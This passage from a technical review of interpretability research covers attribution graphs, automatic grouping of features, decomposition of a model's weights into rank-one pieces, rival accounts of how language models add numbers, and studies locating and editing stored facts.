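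Birardi and Paulo (*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, 2025) tested a hand-made grouping of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, which puts 21 features into five supernodes. They took questions about cities in the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model's answer changed to Austin for 38 of the 49 states, while random features never did this. The groups for the other states came from the researchers' automatic method because nobody had made any by hand.

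These swaps show that the groups can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. A swap counted as a success if changing any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, and features for "Austin" may promote that word directly. Changing only the Texas group would test that step better.

Attribution graphs also fail on many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where their graphs were "essentially useless" because the method doesn't explain attention. For example, a model can complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" because an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the head attended to it. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the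 researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words.

Where a graph shows a connection, it predicts the real model fairly well. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers changed activations in both the real model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later and increasingly different after that.

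### Automatic grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by the directions they write and by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed. Later researchers have tried grouping features by when they are active, by what they do on a set of prompts, and by their written descriptions.

Birardi and Paulo group features by their activity on a few related prompts. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and on "the" and "as" in other prompts, always just before the word "capital". They therefore labelled it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features that match on both form a supernode.

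In the Dallas graph, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. These groups carried 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the 21 features in the hand-made version. But they changed the answer to Austin for 40 states, compared with 38 for the hand-made version, so the hundreds of extra features hardly improved control over the answer.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters MLP neurons by two profiles: how much each input word contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. For every pair of neurons, it measures how similar each profile is, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the two values with a harmonic mean. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.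 If they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their combined similarity is zero, which keeps them apart.

The researchers then use spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as connections in a graph and divides the graph into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. This graph differs from the network's own wiring, since two neurons can be very similar without directly influencing each other. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under a standard clustering method. The boundaries between clusters are less clear, with a separation score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves.

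The clusters still had recognisable effects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a "capital city" cluster made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had stopped after finding the state. Most other clusters had little effect on their own.

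Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature using the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. The model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others to those groups in batches, and revises the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

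The researchers compared these groups with hand-made ones in 15 graphs. For each group, a language model received a summary and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions matched a member of the group. In a separate test, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate a member.

| Grouping | Correct feature (%) | Correct texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8 | 81.7 |
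| Automatic, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random | 22.1 | 54.7 |
| Guessing | 10 | 50 |

The feature test favours the automatic method because both use the same kind of feature description. A person may group features with different descriptions because they have the same role on the prompt, as with the three "digital" features. The two methods did about equally well on the text test, which is fairer.

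The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. GPT-5 mini had access to the question and the model's likely answers, which may have revealed which group to look for. But suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

The method worked less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. It ignores the features' positions, layers and connections. Patel and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and used another language model to choose ten graphs for people to inspect. In one of the two interesting graphs, features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork" in a sentence about a highway, which suggests that it was already planning to name a river.

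### Tests of a proposed group

A group is easier to test if suppressing it should change the model's output in a specific way. Ameisen and colleagues found groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed to handle the final digits in 36 + 59 = 95. When they suppressed the group for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the group for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They also usually chose the range of layers where intervening had the largest effect, which makes this kind of test easier to pass.

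Changing a cluster's strength in both directions gives more information than ablation alone. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user has forgotten which of five pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Ablating a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling its strength lowered it to 20%, as the label suggests. But ablating a cluster labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" also raised the rate, to 56%, although its label suggests the rate should fall.

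Intervening on random groups of features shows whether any similar intervention would have worked. Birardi and Paulo matched their random groups to the proposed groups in number of features and distribution over layers. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended answer.

| Question | Proposed groups (%) | Random groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8 | 0.7 |
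| Author of the book with a character | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9 | 1.1 |

For each swap, the researchers used the best of several attempts at different strengths, so the figures don't show how often a single attempt would work. They also didn't match the random groups for how active their features were, and less active features might have less effect, so they ran another comparison using features chosen to have the same total influence in the graph, regardless of group. These gave the intended answer only 4.2% of the time for capitals and 4.4% for authors.

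The choice of measure also matters. In three of the four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the proposed groups did, but they rarely produced the intended answer. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a group, since almost any disruption can do it.

None of these tests shows whether the parts of a group depend on one another. To find out, researchers can compare the effect of ablating them together with the sum of their separate effects. Suppose ablating either of two features lowers the logit difference by 1:

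| Effect of ablating both | Likely relationship |
|---|---|
| 2 | They contribute independently |
| More than 2 | Each can partly replace the other |
| 1 | The model needs both for the same contribution |

Two independent features may still belong together if they have the same meaning or role, but the ablation gives no extra reason to group them. Gong and colleagues found an example of replacement when they ablated the main and backup name mover heads together.

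Birardi and Paulo changed the city, state and capital groups singly, in pairs and all together. Changing all three gave the best result in only 15% of the swaps between states. Leaving the group for the input, such as the city, unchanged raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points across their sets of questions. The groups may interfere with one another, but changing all three at once may also push the activations too far, since the best strengths were well below the default.

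## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

Supernodes and neuron clusters group parts of a network by what they do on particular prompts. They don't describe the weights, which produce the activations and are the same for every input. A transcoder doesn't describe the weights either, because it replaces an MLP layer with a network of a different form. Someone who understands the transcoder's features still doesn't know which of the model's own weights to change to alter a behaviour.

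Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights instead. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons scattered over several layers, so no single neuron or layer is the mechanism. If one writes all the network's weights as one long vector, the mechanism can be another vector of the same length, with non-zero entries only for the weights that store the fact. Removing this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

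### Three requirements for a parameter component

Braun and colleagues call such vectors parameter components. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components P₁, P₂, … to meet three requirements. The components should add up to the original weights θ (faithfulness), the network should need few of them on any input (minimality), and each should involve as little of the network's machinery as possible (simplicity). Each requirement has its own loss:

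L_faithfulness = average of (θ − Σ P_c)² over all weights

L_minimality = difference between the output with θ and the output with only the k most important components

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ over all singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1

A matrix's rank is its number of non-zero singular values, and a rank-one matrix responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction. The last loss therefore favours components that use few directions and few layers. "Faithfulness" is stricter here than for circuits, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

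A toy network shows how the three requirements work together. It copies two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, to its outputs through two shared neurons:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

y₁ = 0.6h₁ − 0.2h₂,  y₂ = −0.2h₁ + 0.4h₂

The input (1, 0) gives neuron values of (2, 1) and an output of (1, 0). Both neurons are active whichever number is present. The table compares three ways of dividing the weights. In each, the parts add up exactly to the original weights.

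| Division | Components needed for the input (1, 0) | Total rank of those components |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network as one component | 1 of 1 | 4 |
| One component per neuron | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| One component per copied number | 1 of 2 | 2 |

In the last division, the first component contains the weights from x₁ to both neurons and from both neurons to y₁. Removing the other component leaves the output at (1, 0), but removing the second neuron changes it to (1.2, −0.4). Minimality and simplicity together favour the last division, even though each of its mechanisms uses both neurons and spans two layers.

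APD chooses the k components for an input by estimating each one's effect from gradients, as attribution patching does for activations. It then runs the network with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.

### Random masks on rank-one pieces

APD is impractical for larger networks, because every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also has to guess k in advance, and gradients can be poor estimates of a component's effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They divide each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

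W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Here V_c is the direction that piece c reads, and U_c is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. Each piece belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers consists of several pieces. The researcher has to group these afterwards.

Instead of choosing the top k, the method trains a small network for each piece to predict its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). It then multiplies the piece by a random mask:

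mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of it, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises high values of g and any change in the output caused by weakening the pieces. In the toy network with the input (1, 0), the pieces for the second number can have g = 0, because the output is still (1, 0) if their strengths are, say, 0.3 and 0.8.

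This rule solves only part of the redundancy problem. If two pieces can replace each other, they can't both have g = 0, because some masks would remove both. But one can have g = 1 and the other g = 0, so the list of needed pieces may still leave out a backup.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. They supplied 20 pieces, and training used five, each matching one feature's direction almost perfectly. Their lengths were within 1% of the true ones on average, whereas APD's were about 10% too short. When the model had an extra matrix in the middle that passes the two dimensions on unchanged, the method found two more pieces for that matrix, while APD failed.

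The two methods gave different results for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both divided its input matrix into 100 components, one per function. APD also divided the output matrix into about 100, while the newer method found 50 pieces that were all active together and so amounted to one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poorly chosen k. But their own method also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function when they set the penalty on g too high. They could reject that result because it reproduced the network's output badly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a small change to the training later removed most of this splitting.

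### A language model in 9,972 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, extends the approach from toy networks to a language model. The researchers trained a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 pieces they started with, 9,972 remained in use after they trained the decomposition, and a token position needs 205 of them on average.

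Their main change was to train on the most damaging permitted masks as well as random ones, which can easily miss a rare combination that ruins the output. An optimiser searches for these damaging masks, and training penalises the damage they do. The researchers found that without this step in training, such a search could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

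| Pieces used | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

When the model runs with only the pieces marked as needed, it assigns the correct token about 21% less probability on a typical prediction. The loss is lower when the other pieces are partly present, so they still contribute something.

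*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares its pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active units, the pieces increase the loss less, under all three ways of counting units. But the pieces were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the training objectives are matched, the pieces no longer have a consistent advantage, although they still do better on objectives they weren't trained on.

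A language model also tried to spot the odd one out among texts that activate a unit. When the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1, it did about as well with the pieces as with transcoders trained layer by layer. The clearest difference was in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Larger transcoders split their features, but the method used no more pieces when it was given up to four times as many.

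### Pronouns, brackets and emoticons

The new method can also divide attention matrices, and most of the resulting pieces span several heads. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece are active on almost every token and direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. The "previous token head" in this layer is therefore only the strongest part of a mechanism that several heads share.

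To study a whole behaviour, the researchers used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One route through the pieces carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and another responds to the verb by making pronouns such as "her" more likely. Removing one attention piece at the end of the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

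They then searched for the pieces needed for this one prediction, first with adversarial masks and then without. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

| Set of pieces | Others reduced to their g values | Others at random strengths | Others at the most damaging strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

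The six pieces are a readable account of the two routes and predict "her" with higher probability than the full model does. They also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they leave out pieces that can completely change the answer when only some of those omitted pieces are present. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have this fault, because the usual test, which the six pieces pass, ablates everything outside the circuit at once. The 150 pieces are a safer account, but the researchers explained only the main routes through them.

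In a second example, the model has to close the angle bracket in "< u , v >". Removing one MLP piece lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, which suggests these pieces identify the type of bracket.

The researchers also edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons, changing the direction it writes so that it promotes the letter "o". This turns any emoticon into a surprised face. The edit needed no training examples, but LoRA, which trains added weights, made the same change with fewer side effects when it had 947 examples. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but not on text in general. The researchers chose this task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, so this edit may be easier than most.

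### What would refute a decomposition

A decomposition of the weights can be tested because, if it is correct, removing the supposedly inactive pieces on a given input, wholly or partly and in any combination, will not change the output. A single combination that does change it is a counterexample.

The words "in any combination" matter because a useless decomposition could pass a weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) imagine a separate component for every training example, designed to give the right output on that example alone. If the test removed all the other components at once, this lookup table would pass without describing anything in the network. It fails if the test can leave some of the others in, because they interfere with the output.

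The language model decomposition also fails by the strictest standard. The researchers used an optimiser to search for damaging masks and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The last result is far worse than guessing, since a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score below 11.

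The researchers argue that the strictest standard is too strict. Suppose 100 inactive mechanisms each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, so removing all 100 changes nothing. But an optimiser that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 0.5, even though the network wasn't using any of them. To limit this, the evaluation applies the same removals to every token in a batch, so the optimiser can't adapt them to each input. This makes the failures at 160 steps harder to dismiss as noise, though the optimiser may still exploit some noise because it has tens of thousands of pieces to adjust.

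Nobody has established how many steps a decomposition should withstand. The researchers suggest considering the removals someone would want to make. For example, a developer might remove the pieces that matter only for biology and then need the model to behave normally on everything else.

### Size, cost and the meaning of "simple"

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, yet explaining it takes a much larger network. The network that predicts g has eight layers to the model's four, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. Each training step also includes several rounds of searching for damaging masks.

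The results also depend on the settings. According to the researchers' own guide, the penalty on g is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active at once. In the earlier multi-layer toy networks, the results also varied with the random starting weights.

Simplicity is the hardest requirement to define. Two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix, so restricting the rank doesn't always separate them. The 2026 method therefore adds a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of positions at which a piece matters, so the penalty rises slightly faster than n. One piece that matters at 500 positions receives a penalty of about 4,480, while two pieces that matter at 250 each receive a total of about 3,990. If the penalty is too weak, the method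 tends to combine unrelated meanings into fewer pieces. The researchers chose its form largely by trial and error, and say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

The pieces also do not yet amount to single mechanisms that span layers, which the approach was meant to find. The researchers grouped some pieces, including ones in layers 1 and 2 that respond to opening angle brackets. But their method groups only pieces that matter at the same token position, so it can miss a query at one word that works with a key at another. They rarely used the groups and mostly analysed pieces of single matrices.

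## What does each approach say about the same behaviour?

Explanations by neurons and by directions can seem to conflict when they describe the same process at different levels. Researchers have studied addition and factual recall in both ways, so these behaviours are good cases for checking whether the explanations really conflict.

### Addition by many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems with numbers up to 300. To find the important components, they patched in activations from problems with different answers. For addition, six attention heads and all the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.97 when the researchers mean-ablated the other heads. Faithfulness here measures how close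 the right answer's logit comes to the highest logit, not the share of sums the circuit gets right.

The heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, where the later MLP layers work out the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers compared each neuron's pattern of activity with a list of rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". A neuron matched a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the problems that fit the rule. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons matched at least one rule.

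The table shows three invented neurons of this kind applied to 36 + 59. Each neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule.

| Rule for the result | 95 | 94 | 85 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 90 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule determines the answer, but only 95 fits all three. If a researcher removes the "ends in 5" neuron, 95 still has the highest total, 2. This overlap helps explain a result from Nikankin and colleagues. When they ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Ablating neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons for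 rules that didn't apply.

The account has no rule for 9% of the important neurons and only partly explains the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent the numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activation at a number a is approximately

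h_a = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the number completes one turn each time it increases by T. Together with the linear term a, the circles form a generalised helix.

On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. Here is 36 + 59 on each circle:

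| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The result is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The linear term separates 95 from 195. The circles with smaller periods are needed because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so an error of 10° would move the result by almost three. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the same error would still leave 5 as the nearest digit.

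The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with a different first number and patching in the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from patching in the real activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the rest, but one fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

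Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked for the components that do the adding. In GPT-J, a few heads copy the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. The model completed 80% of the prompts with only about 1% of the neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these intact neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

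They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but didn't find that calculation in the neurons. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. On three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than principal components, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

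### Addition by rough size and last digit

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the calculation of 36 + 59 as parallel paths. One path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Another combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The features for "6 plus 9" act like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such a step because a standard neuron cannot detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active on the first two sums because both inputs are positive, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, which do not equal 5. Gated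 neurons like Llama's can escape this limit because they multiply two inputs. The helix account has the same gap between the separate numbers and their sum, and table-like features are one candidate for filling it.

When the researchers suppressed the group for the final 6 in the test described earlier, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. Their work is therefore good evidence that the paths are separate, but only weak evidence that the account is complete.

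The table-like features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998 instead.

### Where the accounts of addition conflict

Many of the rules and waves are the same thing. Suppose a neuron reads the sum s from the circle with period 10 and computes

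ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron is active. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron outputs 0. One researcher could label this neuron "the result ends in 5", and another could describe it as a wave with period 10. The last-digit path in Claude's graph is a third description of the same kind of calculation.

The accounts differ on whether the computation has ordered steps. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe layers that first build the sum and then read it. The accounts also differ on how much the circles explain. Some neurons detect properties that don't match the four periods, such as multiples of 8 in subtraction. Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums with particular first digits, which waves describe poorly.

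Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of model and task. The rule-based account is most detailed for Llama3-8B, while the helix account is most detailed for GPT-J. The tests of GPT-J also differed. It answered 80.5% of the sums correctly when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt included an instruction, but only 23% when the numbers went up to 300 and there was no instruction.

Work in 2026 has brought the accounts closer together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to Fourier features, which are waves like those in the helix. The model also uses this mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), all 28 neurons are in layer 18 and write to a 16-dimensional subspace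 found with DAS. Setting the neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

Here, one explanation includes both a very short list of neurons and a distributed representation. The length of the list isn't directly comparable to the 200 neurons per layer in the earlier work. Removing 28 neurons is enough to break most of the behaviour, but many more must be kept to preserve it when the others are ablated.

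*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also found 87 features for addition in a published transcoder for the same layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 30.6%, and 63 of them were closely aligned with neurons. Arora and colleagues had already found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit or tens digit of a sum, as the features in Claude do. The units in Anthropic's account are therefore not just products of the transcoder.

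Other evidence suggests that some of these neurons contribute to arithmetic in general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons separately on symbolic problems, code and word problems. The three rankings overlapped most when the researchers compared roughly the top 50–100 neurons per layer, and less when they included lower-ranked neurons.

So far, the component account has been better at predicting which problems a model does worse on when a researcher removes particular neurons. The helix account has been better at predicting the effect of replacing one number with another, including numbers left out of the fit. Both are compatible with GPT-J's most common mistake, which was to be off by exactly 10. This accounted for more than 70% of its wrong numerical answers, and would happen if the model got the last digit right but the size slightly wrong.

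Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by changing the helix for the sum while leaving the helices for the two numbers unchanged. For 36 + 59, they could set the sum's helix to 98 after layer 18 of GPT-J. If the later layers use only the sum's helix, the model should answer 98. If many later neurons still apply their own rules to 36 and 59, they should continue to push the output towards 95. Running the same test on Llama3-8B with the same prompts would show whether the two models add differently.

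### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

The component account of factual recall began with the search for neurons that hold individual facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences with a missing word and used gradients to score each MLP neuron's contribution to the right word. The model expressed the fact less strongly when they suppressed the highest-scoring neurons and more strongly when they amplified them. They acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and hadn't examined how the neurons interact.

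In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for larger sites. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to its value in the run without noise and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

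The most important activations were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs there store the association between the Space Needle and Seattle. Their account combines the two approaches, since they attribute the fact to a few layers but treat it as a pattern across each layer's neurons.

As a test, they rewrote facts by changing one MLP matrix, a method they called ROME. In simplified form, if k is the layer's internal activation for the subject and v is the output that would produce the new fact, the edit is

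W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix W′ satisfies W′k = v. ROME uses a version that also limits the effect on other subjects. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation to other phrasings peaked at layer 18, a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. These locations agreed with the causal tracing results, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

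### Why an edit doesn't confirm a location

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results more closely and found that where tracing locates a fact barely predicts where an edit will work. Both findings can be true if edits work best in the middle layers on average but the best layer for a particular fact has little to do with its tracing result.

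An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that did not produce the original answer. Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 20 adds nothing. If a researcher edits layer 20 to add 6 to the logit of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though layer 10 still adds 4 to "Seattle". Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant pathways, described earlier, shows another way this can happen.

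The result therefore refutes the argument that a successful edit confirms a location, and it undermines using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't even show that changing that component was necessary or the best option. Causal tracing could still be right about normal recall, because it measures which activations carry the information when the model answers, while editing measures where changing the weights can override that answer.

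The relationship between tracing results and the best layers to edit also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest causal tracing results were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so the difference is probably not due to unreliable tracing.

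Even so, tracing may not identify one layer per fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the Space Needle's location, the layer varied between 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but they are consistent with a process spread over a band of layers, where a small change in wording can change which layer has the strongest effect.

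Locating facts more precisely may still help with editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons and reported more successful edits, with less damage to unrelated facts, than earlier methods based on causal tracing. This result is a practical reason to look for individual neurons, but by the argument above, it isn't evidence that those neurons originally stored the fact.

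### Facts in few places or many

The strongest recent evidence for explaining behaviour by a few components concerns how models recognise the subject of a fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one entity, such as a person or place, and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. Some also responded to an alias, an acronym, a misspelling or the name in another language. When the researchers activated one of these neurons at a placeholder word, the model could often recall facts about the matching entity, while activating the wrong entity's neuron worked less well. The effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models, so models may not generally work this way.

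A neuron that identifies the Space Needle may only give later layers access to the landmark's location, height and age, which could be stored across many components. This would reconcile the entity neurons with Shone and Dunlap's finding that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. It would also fit earlier experiments in which McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer on factual prompts and later layers made up for much of the loss. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the distributed position in its title.

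The original knowledge neurons may also do something other than store facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the gradient method on one layer of a language model with 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to a set of 27 that the researchers thought directed the flow of information, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Many of the same neurons appeared for unrelated facts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. This test is too limited to overturn the results for BERT, but it shows that a neuron can have a high gradient score because it influences the answer, even if it doesn't store it.

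Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" also contains two paths. One goes from "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports in general, and the other goes from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other path. A method that scores neurons by their effect on "basketball" will therefore find neurons that carry information about the question as well as neurons that carry information about Jordan.

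The component account has better predicted how models access facts. At least in Qwen2.5-7B, activating one entity neuron can make several facts about that entity available. The distributed account better predicts that a model will still recall facts after losing a layer, that edits will work in many places, and that the most important layer will change with the wording.

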